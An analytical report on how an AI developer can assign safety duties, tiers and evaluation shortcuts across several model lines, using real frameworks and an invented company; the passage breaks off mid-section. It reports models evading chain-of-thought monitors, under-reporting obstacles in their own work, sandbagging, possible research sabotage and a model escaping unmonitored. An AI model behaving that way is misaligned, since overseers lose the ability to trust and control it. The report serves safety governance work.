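# Dividing safety responsibilities among several AI model lines owned by one developer

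## What model lines are and why their safety duties must be divided

A model line is a series of AI models that a company develops and sells under one product plan, such as a flagship series for hard problems or a small, cheap series for routine work. Large AI developers run several lines at once. The company that owns them, called the parent, is responsible for their joint results, but the models differ in what they can do, who may use them and how closely the company can monitor that use. The parent therefore has to decide the safety obligations for each model, meaning which risks staff must assess before release, which protections they must add, what they must monitor and report afterwards, and when they must hold the model back.

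### Four developers and their lines

In November 2026, Anthropic had five lines of Claude models, which Goel lists in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* as Haiku, Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos. Goel reports that Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work, then moving down to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 for easier tasks, or up to Fable or Mythos for harder ones.

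Five model names can cover fewer than five separately trained models. A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, run a classifier (a second program that screens for misuse), restrict access, or guard the weights against theft. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to all users. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. Both cost 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, where tokens are the small units of text by which developers bill. Anthropic's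 *System Card* (2026) for the preceding release called the pair "two configurations" of one model. Each is a separate model version, meaning a particular set of weights together with its safeguards and tools.

OpenAI divides its range more by task difficulty and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Astra costs as much as Fable and Sol a quarter of that, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Both models share one system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published this card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. The company's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, also lists Luna, Terra, Cyber, Rosalind and an image generator. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI wrote an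 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

Google had two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, on the market shortly before Anthropic's November launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Since 2024 Google has also published open-weight models under the name Gemma, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. Black Forest Labs, a maker of image generators, distilled its closed premium model into smaller, open-weight versions, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes this as a cheap way to move capabilities from a large model to a small one with little loss of performance.

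A developer that releases a model with open weights cannot monitor downloaded copies, close the accounts of people who misuse them or take the model back. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a small set of chosen examples, and may remove its refusals that way. Meta's rules on severe risk account for this by rating a model's risk for the planned type of release (closed, limited or open-weight), according to the Frontier Model Forum. The same capabilities can therefore receive different ratings.

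Some models never reach a customer. In internal deployment, a developer's staff or automated research systems use a model in their work. A model that helps to build other models can damage them. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's list of ways this could happen: a model could alter evaluation results, generate unsuitable training data or plant vulnerabilities in research software. Such work may look ordinary and cause no harm until a later model depends on it. Infobae reports that OpenAI evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before widening the model's internal use.

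### What ties the lines together

Many model lines descend from others. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A specialised model can also be closely related to other models. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 for research on software vulnerabilities, is an Astra model.

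Distillation transfers a model's capabilities more readily than its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model can acquire a teacher's advanced skills without the protections that governed their use. The warning concerns outsiders who copy a model without permission, but part of the mechanism is the same when a company distils its own flagship. A classifier that screens the flagship's traffic does not become part of the student, so the developer has to install one for the student too. OpenAI also points out that a student trained on many benign coding answers may pick up skills that are useful to an attacker. A team building a cheap programming assistant can therefore create a hazard without intending to.

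Model lines also depend on shared systems and people. OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors the tasks its models carry out and can stop them. Central monitoring saves each team from building its own, but a single fault in it could leave the company unable to monitor several models at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several models or safeguards fail together.

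Some evidence suggests that monitoring has weaknesses of this kind. OpenAI staff use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it generates before its answer. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that "Astra class models" could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding rests largely on tests in which staff instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't prove that the models do so in ordinary work. But it applies to a whole class of models, and any line that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring would share the weakness.

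In a more everyday case, the GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol both omitted obstacles from reports on their own work more often than GPT-6 Astra had, and in early tests both gave in more easily to attempts to bypass their rules. A shared cause is a reasonable guess, since both models had the same two problems, but it is unconfirmed. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals and said it was investigating the omissions.

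A developer's model lines also share its name, so an incident involving one can hurt the others. Suppose that a small, cheap model helps an intruder into a hospital's computers. The hospital will turn to the company whose name is on the product, and a bank that uses the same company's flagship may suspend it until it learns whether the flagship has the same fault. The part of an incident's cost that falls on the developer's other lines is its spillover loss. Investors are exposed to every line too. In November 2026, Hindustan Times expected Anthropic's stock market debut later that month, and anyone who buys Anthropic shares takes on the liabilities of both Haiku and Mythos.

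### Where safety obligations come from

A developer's obligations come from laws, contracts and its own policies, which differ in what they cover. A law may bind the whole company, a contract usually covers a particular product, and a policy may apply to any model above a certain level of capability. As a result, one model can be subject to all three while another has almost no obligations.

The policies are the most detailed of the three on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for these risks. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. All twelve provided for safeguards on deployed models, nine set conditions for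 halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Most frameworks proceed in two steps, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as an "if-then" structure. Staff first test whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, they judge whether safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough for the company to deploy the model or train it further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR surveyed, set two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold also needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to release it. An unreleased prototype could therefore face stricter requirements than a product with millions of customers.

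Law can turn these voluntary promises into binding ones. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer of frontier models must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for those models. A company that breaks its own framework may break the law. But the statute lets developers define their own thresholds, so a vaguely worded promise will create a vague duty. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. It requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

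Contracts add promises to particular customers. A bank might require the developer to report a serious fault within three days, or to keep one model version available for a year. The second promise can conflict with a decision to withdraw that version for safety reasons, unless the contract makes an exception. Contracts also bind users, though they can be hard to enforce. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three rival laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service.

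### Why neither one rule nor separate rules will do

Model lines need different safety duties when their risks differ, even though giving every line the same duties would be the simplest policy. In its November release, OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models, Sol and Astra, at Critical in cybersecurity and at High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement, the capacity to contribute to the development of AI systems. If OpenAI gave Sol all of Astra's duties, staff would spend time containing a self-improvement risk that they had not found at that level in Sol. If it gave Astra only Sol's duties, Astra's self-improvement risk would be left uncovered.

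The difference between the two models may be smaller than the ratings suggest. thezvi notes that Astra and Sol score very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, although other tests separate them clearly. This is a reason to test each line carefully, but it does not justify the uniform rule, because models with equal ratings may still need different safeguards. OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna in the earlier GPT-5.6 generation all High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, yet adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

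A model's price is a poor guide to which safety work it needs. OpenAI tested its models on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and in V8, the engine that runs a web page's code. According to Infobae, Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%. The previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 31.5%. This was OpenAI's own test and covers one kind of attack, but on that measure Sol, the everyday model, had overtaken a flagship only months old. Exempting the cheaper line from cybersecurity work because of its price would have been a serious mistake.

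Letting each team set its own duties independently also fails, because one team's changes can weaken another model's safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards diverted queries on some risky topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but those sessions mattered most for safety. If the Opus team had then loosened Opus 4.8's refusals because programmers found them tiresome, some of the most dangerous questions put to Fable would have gone to a more permissive model. The Fable team would have changed nothing and had no reason to test again.

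Models from different lines can also work together on a single task. Goel reports that Fable 5.2 can delegate simpler work to smaller models, and that Haiku, Sonnet or Opus can consult it on difficult problems. A team that assessed Haiku alone would not learn what Haiku can do with Fable's advice.

So the parent needs rules that differ between lines, set by someone who considers all the lines together. It has eight questions to settle, and it does best to start with the inventory of its models, because it can hardly assign authority over a model it has not listed.

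1. Which models does the company have, prototypes included, and what does each owe under the conditions that place a model in a tier of obligations?
2. When may one model's safety assessment stand in for part of another's?
3. How large is the risk from all the lines together, even if each looks acceptable alone?
4. Where do the interests of the parent, of each line and of the public conflict?
5. Which company in the group is legally responsible?
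6. Who may release, restrict or stop a model?
7. How should the lines share staff, computing power and monitoring?
8. Which lines must stop after an incident, and which may carry on?

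## Listing the models and deciding what each one owes

Staff first make an inventory of every model version the company has. They test and describe each version, then place it in an obligation tier, which sets the level of safety work required. A model enters a tier when it meets that tier's stated conditions.

### The inventory

A model version should be listed as soon as anyone can use it, even if only the researchers who trained it can. A list that starts with product launches leaves out prototypes, test versions that don't refuse requests, and old versions that still run for a single customer. Staff can check the list against the company's computing cluster records, because any model that uses those clusters should be on it.

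From each entry, someone outside the product team should be able to learn:

- which weights the version uses, and which earlier models they descend from
- how capable it is in each area of severe risk
- what bad tendencies testers have found, such as leaving failures out of its reports
- who may use it, and how many people do
- which tools it has, such as internet access or permission to edit company code
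- which safeguards protect it, and which other models those safeguards rely on
- whether the company can take it back

Each model's capability and safeguards need separate entries. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, run it at its strongest settings and give it the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If they tested only the finished product, strong refusals would put a dangerous model in a low tier, which would then no longer require those refusals.

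OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Some models may also do worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers suspect this, OpenAI's framework lets them rely on a cautious upper estimate of capability. Each model's entry therefore needs a date for the next test as well as the latest score.

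Listing what each safeguard relies on would warn an engineer who wanted to loosen Opus 4.8's refusals that Fable 5 depended on them.

Entries also go out of date when a model gains tools or users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, practical work by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and that review is a good time to update its entry. The move from research to internal use can matter a great deal because the model can then do damage outside the company before any customer has seen it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, but employees can later use them with access to the internet and company systems.

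### From an entry to a tier

A company has to choose how many tiers to have. OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk. In 2025 it dropped the lower two, Low and Medium, because they played no part in its operations, and kept High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that the lower levels had helped people judge how dangerous a model was. This is a good objection for a company with many lines. If the company checks only whether a model has reached High, it can't distinguish a small model just under the threshold from one far below it, even though a modest update could push the first over but not the second. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses three tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control.

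Staff should rate each area of risk separately, because a model can be expert in biology and mediocre at hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes in its change log that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The parent can still use a single overall tier, set by the model's highest-risk area, to decide how closely to review the model. Safeguards should follow from the separate ratings, since a model that is dangerous only in biology doesn't need a hacking classifier.

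Each tier also has to specify how strong the evidence must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 framework for generally leaving this out of its sections on safeguards, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A product team required to have "robust" safeguards can decide for itself what robust means, but it has much less room to do so if it must show that outside testers tried for two hundred hours to break them and failed.

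### What a duty attaches to

A rule that "every model" must pass a test is ambiguous, because "model" can mean a set of weights, a version, a product or a whole line, and each of these definitions leaves something out.

| Unit | Duties that suit it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Capability tests, protection against theft | Differences in safeguards and tools; distilled models, which have new weights |
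| Version | Tests of refusals and classifiers | New users or wider permissions for an unchanged version |
| Deployment (a version offered to certain users on certain terms) | Customer checks, monitoring of use | Theft of the weights, harm during training |
| Line | A responsible manager, promises to customers | Prototypes outside any line, one dangerous version among harmless ones |
| Whole company | Incident reporting, shared monitoring | A fault in one model that nobody in particular has to look for |

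The developer therefore needs several units at once, and should attach each duty to whatever creates the risk. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it redefined its AI Safety Levels, which had described both models and their protections, as groups of safeguards only. It did this so that staff could match protections to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

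Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the open and restricted versions of one set of weights, show why it matters whether duties attach to weights or to versions. If duties attached only to weights, Anthropic could test the pair once, with Fable's classifiers switched on, and learn little about Mythos. Assigning duties only by version might lead two teams to protect their own products while neither guarded the weights. A thief who copied the weights would then have a model without Fable's classifiers or Mythos's customer checks.

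Because Mythos and Fable share weights, the developer should assign capability tests and protection against theft to those weights. If testers find a new hacking skill in Mythos, the developer should add it to Fable's entry the same day, because an attacker who breaks Fable's safeguards may gain access to the same skill. Both versions belong in the same tier for the same reason.

Safeguards can differ between models. Anthropic's 2024 policy required products open to everyone to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. For sufficiently trusted users, it required access controls and monitoring. Under the current policy, trusted users can still get exemptions from the classifiers. So Fable's team has to show that the public can't get past its safeguards, and Mythos's team has to show that it admits the right customers and monitors their use.

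### Which models the published rules cover

Existing rules differ a lot in how they treat a cheap public model. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses severe risks from all its publicly deployed models, regardless of capability, including Haiku and Mythos. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A new release doesn't require a new report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

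OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the associated risks. A cheap model can fall outside the framework if it is too weak or if an existing report covers its risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

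The Frontier Governance Framework follows the definitions in law. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. These limits are easy to check, but the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A small model distilled from a powerful teacher may fall below a limit and still have much of the teacher's skill. OpenAI says its most serious risks are still managed mainly under the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on legal computing limits.

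The reporting rules cover fewer of the models that never leave the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports include an internal model only if it could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) or from automated research, and those risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic can leave out a prototype that is about as risky as its predecessor, even if it is a separate model with faults of its own.

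OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades human oversight. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

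A developer can also change a model after release. OpenAI can reassess a model when it allows customers to fine-tune it, publishes its weights or adds a significant new feature. An update or a distilled model can also trigger an assessment if its gain in capability is "unexpectedly significant". The word "unexpectedly" is a weakness, because a team that predicted a large gain could argue that its model is exempt. Dropping the word and measuring the gain would be safer.

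The framework also says that models distilled from a parent model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is sensible, but it doesn't exempt models distilled from a parent at High or Critical. A developer should test those models before assuming they are harmless.

Under the European Code of Practice, a developer's report on a model describes the versions on sale or in use and how their safeguards and risks differ. The developer therefore has to consider the versions together. OpenAI checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

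### Monitoring that starts at a capability level

In August 2026 OpenAI began requiring monitoring based on a model's capabilities, whether or not the model was on sale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for tightening controls that month: the Hugging Face incident in July, and early evidence that the unreleased Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI required monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher" during reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards) and during evaluations with tools. From 7 August, the rule covered all of Astra's tool use.

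Such a rule covers prototypes that have no product name or customers, and it applies to a cheap model as soon as that model becomes capable enough. But it works only if the company measures capability correctly and in time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke out in July, because it had underestimated the model. A developer can reduce this risk by applying the strictest monitoring to every new model until testers show that it needs less. OpenAI already does something similar with its risk tiers, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

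Defining the threshold by a product name is also a problem because the product changes. "Sol capability" presumably meant the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version at the time. If it came to mean the capability of the newest Sol, the threshold would rise with every release, and models that once required monitoring would no longer require it. Using a fixed version or a test score avoids this.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, with perplexity as one of the measures, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers could compare it across companies, but they would also need other tests, because a small model trained mainly on hacking could predict ordinary text poorly and still be dangerous.

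OpenAI has since stopped relying on capability alone to decide what to monitor. By 18 November it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools.

The written rules have been slower to change. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. It gave Astra that rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, but still linked to the 2025 version. Constantin had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough. No revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the end of November.

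The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but it doesn't list those safeguards, which OpenAI discussed in separate posts. Because of the delay, an engineer on the Sol line, which reached Critical in November, can't find all of the line's duties in the framework.

### A worked example

Tarn is an invented company, as are all its figures. It has five model lines and four tiers. In this example, the score on one hacking test stands in for the many tests a real developer would run in several areas of risk.

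| Tier | Score on the hacking test | What the model owes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30% | An inventory entry, basic tests before release, incident reporting |
| 2 | 30% to 49% | Tier 1 duties, new tests after each update, and monitoring for misuse wherever Tarn runs the model |
| 3 | 50% to 74% | Tier 2 duties, a full assessment, safeguards that outside testers have tried to break, and protection of unpublished weights |
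| 4 | 75% or more | Tier 3 duties, plus safeguards and constant monitoring during training and internal use |

A full assessment means identifying, testing and judging a model's severe risks before release. Tarn moves a model up one tier if the company can't withdraw it, or if the model can change the code, data or test results that other models depend on. Good safeguards never move a model down, because Tarn uses them to meet the model's duties.

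| Line | Users and tools | Score | Can Tarn withdraw it? | Yearly revenue | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Frontier, restricted | 400 vetted organisations; runs code and uses the internet | 80% | Yes | $0.9 billion | 4 |
| Tarn General | 60 million people; runs code in a closed environment | 55% | Yes | $3.0 billion | 3 |
| Tarn Small, distilled from General | 200 million people, mostly through other firms' apps; few tools | 40% | Yes, but the apps need time to switch | $0.8 billion | 2 |
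| Tarn Open, with published weights | 2 million downloads; any tools that users add | 25%, or 35% after fine-tuning | No | $0.1 billion, from support contracts | 3 |
| Tarn Next, internal prototype | 900 employees and their research agents; can edit training code | 70% | Yes | None | 4 |

Frontier's score alone puts it in Tier 4. Its customer checks reduce the danger from strangers, but a customer could still lose control of its account, and someone could steal the weights. General earns more than the other lines combined, but its score puts it only in Tier 3.

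Small has the most users. Its score of 40% puts it in Tier 2, well above the level where basic tests would be enough. Tarn tested it separately because it descends from General, which is in Tier 3. An update that added ten points would move Small into Tier 3, so its team must rerun the test after every update.

Open is by far the weakest model, but it still needs a full assessment. Anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it, so Tarn's testers fine-tuned it themselves, as OpenAI's framework recommends for models whose weights the company plans to publish. The score rose from 25% to 35%, which corresponds to Tier 2. Open then went up one tier because Tarn can't recall it. If somebody finds a better way to fine-tune it next year, Tarn can't add a new safeguard to two million copies.

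Tarn can't rely on monitoring or refusals once Open's weights are public, so it has to justify release by what the model can't do. Before publication, testers must show that even their highest-scoring fine-tuned copy scores well below 50%, where Tier 3 begins for an ordinary model. If they can't, Tarn may still sell access to the model from its own computers, where classifiers and account checks work, but it shouldn't publish the weights. Meta takes a similar approach when it rates a model for the planned type of release.

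Next has no customers, so a rule that covered only products would miss it. Its score would put it in Tier 3, but its permission to edit training code moves it to Tier 4. In its policy, Anthropic warns of sabotage by models in this position. Tarn therefore has to monitor Next from training onwards. Tarn could return Next to Tier 3 by removing this permission, provided that Next had no other way to change the models or their tests.

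### Would one strict standard be better?

Tiers give managers who want an early launch a reason to manipulate scores. They may choose easy test settings, or stop improving a model at 49% until after its release. If Tarn applied its Tier 4 duties to every model, nobody would gain from a lower score and staff wouldn't spend time arguing about thresholds. The July failure at OpenAI also supports a single standard, since a rule covering every model would have required monitoring of the one that escaped.

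These duties would take considerable staff time, however. Suppose that Tarn releases 24 versions a year, 12 of them in Small, and that a full assessment takes 150 staff-weeks. Fully assessing all 24 would take 3,600 staff-weeks, but Tarn's 60 assessors each work 45 weeks a year, for a total of 2,700. If Small's versions take 40 staff-weeks each and the other 12 get full assessments, the total is 2,280. That leaves 420 staff-weeks for repeat tests and incidents, not counting any time saved by reusing earlier results. The monitoring duties would also use extra computing power.

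Tarn could hire more assessors, but until they start, a rule that exceeds the team's capacity tends to produce shallow work. Anthropic's policy once required comprehensive assessments every three months, which led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, so in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to as much as six months. That problem concerned timing within one policy, but Tarn's assessors would face the same pressure if they had to give every version of Small as much attention as Frontier.

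Tarn also can't apply a single standard in the same way to every line. It can monitor General's users but not Open's, because Open's weights are published. To keep a single standard, Tarn would have to stop publishing weights or write an exception for Open, and an exception would again require rules for which responsibilities apply to which model.

Tarn can still make its tiers much harder to game. It can start every new version with Tier 4 monitoring and move it down only after testers from outside its line have measured it. It can also put models within three points of a threshold in the higher tier, so that stopping at 49% gains nothing. Duties that take little work, such as the inventory entry and incident reporting, apply to all five lines anyway. A determined manager might find a way to influence the tests, but would need help from people who don't share in the line's profits.

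## When one model's safety assessment may stand in for another's

Staff can skip part of a full assessment when a new model (the candidate) closely resembles one they have already assessed (the reference model). If Tarn, the invented company, changes only General's writing style, its assessors would probably learn little from repeating months of work on biological weapons risks. But two models can look alike on quick tests and still differ in how they behave or in how well their safeguards work.

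### The European rule

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, lets a developer treat a candidate model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a candidate may rely on a reference for biology and still need full evaluations for hacking. The comparison is also between individual versions, so one that covers Claude Fable doesn't cover Claude Mythos, although the two share weights.

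A reference model must normally have completed a full assessment. The developer must have judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the Code assumes is true of a company's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable. As an exception, a model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment.

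The candidate then has to meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios:** after identifying the candidate's risks, staff foresee no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- **Scores:** on up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill in question, the candidate scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
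- **Known differences:** staff know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and have no other reason to think that it is greater.

When staff judge the scores and the known differences, they must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. The Code doesn't set a numerical margin.

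Tarn's lines show why a lower test score isn't enough for one model to rely on another's assessment. General scores lower than Frontier on the hacking test, but Tarn accepted Frontier's risks partly because it vets Frontier's customers. General is open to people Tarn would never have admitted to Frontier, so Frontier's assessment can't stand in for General's. Small scores lower than General, and the comparison between them is fairer because both serve the public. Tarn would still have to check that General's safeguards work equally well when people use Small through another firm's app. Open can't rely on any other line's assessment, because the other lines' safeguards depend on Tarn's control of the model.

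### What the developer saves

If a candidate qualifies, the developer doesn't have to engage independent evaluators before release, publish a summary of its report on the model, or give outside researchers free access after release, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. If the candidate qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it can also skip the update that the Code otherwise requires every six months for the developer's most capable models.

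The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and suggests a public call of the same length to find outside evaluators. A developer that would run these one after the other saves eight weeks if it can skip both by relying on another model's assessment.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker imagines a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The speaker says that if the developer can show Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have very few specific things to do for them. The chapter requires detail in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't expressly exempt a qualifying model from the developer's internal evaluations. The developer must still send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison, keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents.

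These exemptions weaken oversight because the developer can drop outside evaluators and the published summary as soon as it decides that its own model qualifies. Outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice a bad comparison, and a published summary would let others question it. Without either, the AI Office is the main outside check.

A reference can also lose its status, for example when testers discover a hacking skill they had missed. The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the candidate's assessment that it had skipped. That is a long time to sell a model based on an assessment that no longer holds. Other parts of the Code limit the danger. A developer may proceed only while it judges the risks acceptable, and must update its report within a reasonable time if that judgement is materially undermined. Tarn could limit the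 danger further by recording in its inventory which models depend on each reference. When a reference fails, Tarn's assessors could then repeat the relevant danger tests on those models within days and complete the remaining work within the six months.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic's policy lets staff analyse similar models together in a Risk Report, but it doesn't define "similar". It sets no limit on how much the models' scores may differ, and no deadline for reconsidering a group when one model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Staff can share reasoning across the models, but they must still include test results and safeguards for each one.

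For public models, Anthropic requires a separate analysis between Risk Reports only if there is a significant gain in capability. A new model that was more inclined to deceive than its predecessor but no more capable wouldn't meet that condition. Its system card might describe the change, but the fuller analysis could wait up to six months for the next Risk Report.

OpenAI has a similar gap. At its six-month check, it can skip updating a model's report if the model passes the European comparison or if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The corresponding European exemption also requires that the model's tendencies and affordances, such as the tools it can use, have stayed the same. If an update made a model more likely to leave obstacles out of its own reports, as happened with GPT-6.2, but no more capable, OpenAI's wording would let staff skip the six-month update. The gap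 is limited because they would still have to update the report if the change materially undermined the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a fully assessed version of General answers 62% of 400 biology questions correctly and a candidate answers 63%. These figures are invented, like all of Tarn's. A test of this size can't show that the two models are almost identical, even though their scores are close.

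If each version answered its own random set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, would be:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 400) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The observed difference is one point, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −5.7 to +7.7 points. The candidate could be clearly weaker than the reference or nearly eight points stronger. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points, roughly a third of its current width, would take about 4,500 questions per model. That is 11 times as many, because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

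Tarn can do much better by giving both versions the same questions. Both will get most of the easy ones right and most of the hardest ones wrong, and those questions reveal nothing about the difference between them. Only the questions on which they disagree count:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 232 | 16 |
| **Reference wrong** | 20 | 132 |

The scores are still 62% and 63%, but the versions disagree on only 36 questions, or 9%. For paired answers, the standard error is the square root of the disagreement rate minus the squared difference, divided by the number of questions:

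√((0.09 − 0.01²) / 400) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The interval now runs from about −1.9 to +3.9 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points would take about 860 questions instead of 4,500. Tarn would need more questions if the two versions disagreed more often, about 1,900 if they disagreed on 20% of them.

The safer rule for Tarn is to pass the candidate only if the top of the interval is below the largest gain Tarn will allow. With a limit of 2 points, a top end of +3.9 fails. Because the candidate already scores one point higher, the interval could be no wider than plus or minus 1 point, which would take about 3,500 paired questions at a 9% disagreement rate. If Tarn instead passed the candidate whenever the test found no statistically significant difference, it would pass on either interval above, since both include zero, and a team could make passing easier by asking fewer questions.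 The Code's glossary mentions sample size, significance and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real difference) as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but it sets no minimum for any of them.

The Code's requirement is also harder to meet with several benchmarks, because all of the candidate's scores must be no higher than the reference's. A candidate exactly as capable as the reference would score higher on about half of its tests by chance. On ten unrelated tests, it would score no higher on all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. The comparison therefore needs some margin, but Tarn should choose the tests and the margin before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise a team could leave out the test its model failed, or try ten slightly different versions and submit the one that happened to pass.

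Adding questions can't fix a poor test. If both versions score 99%, the test has almost no room to show that the candidate is better. If testers gave the reference good tools and the candidate bad ones, a larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more precise.

### Small increases that add up

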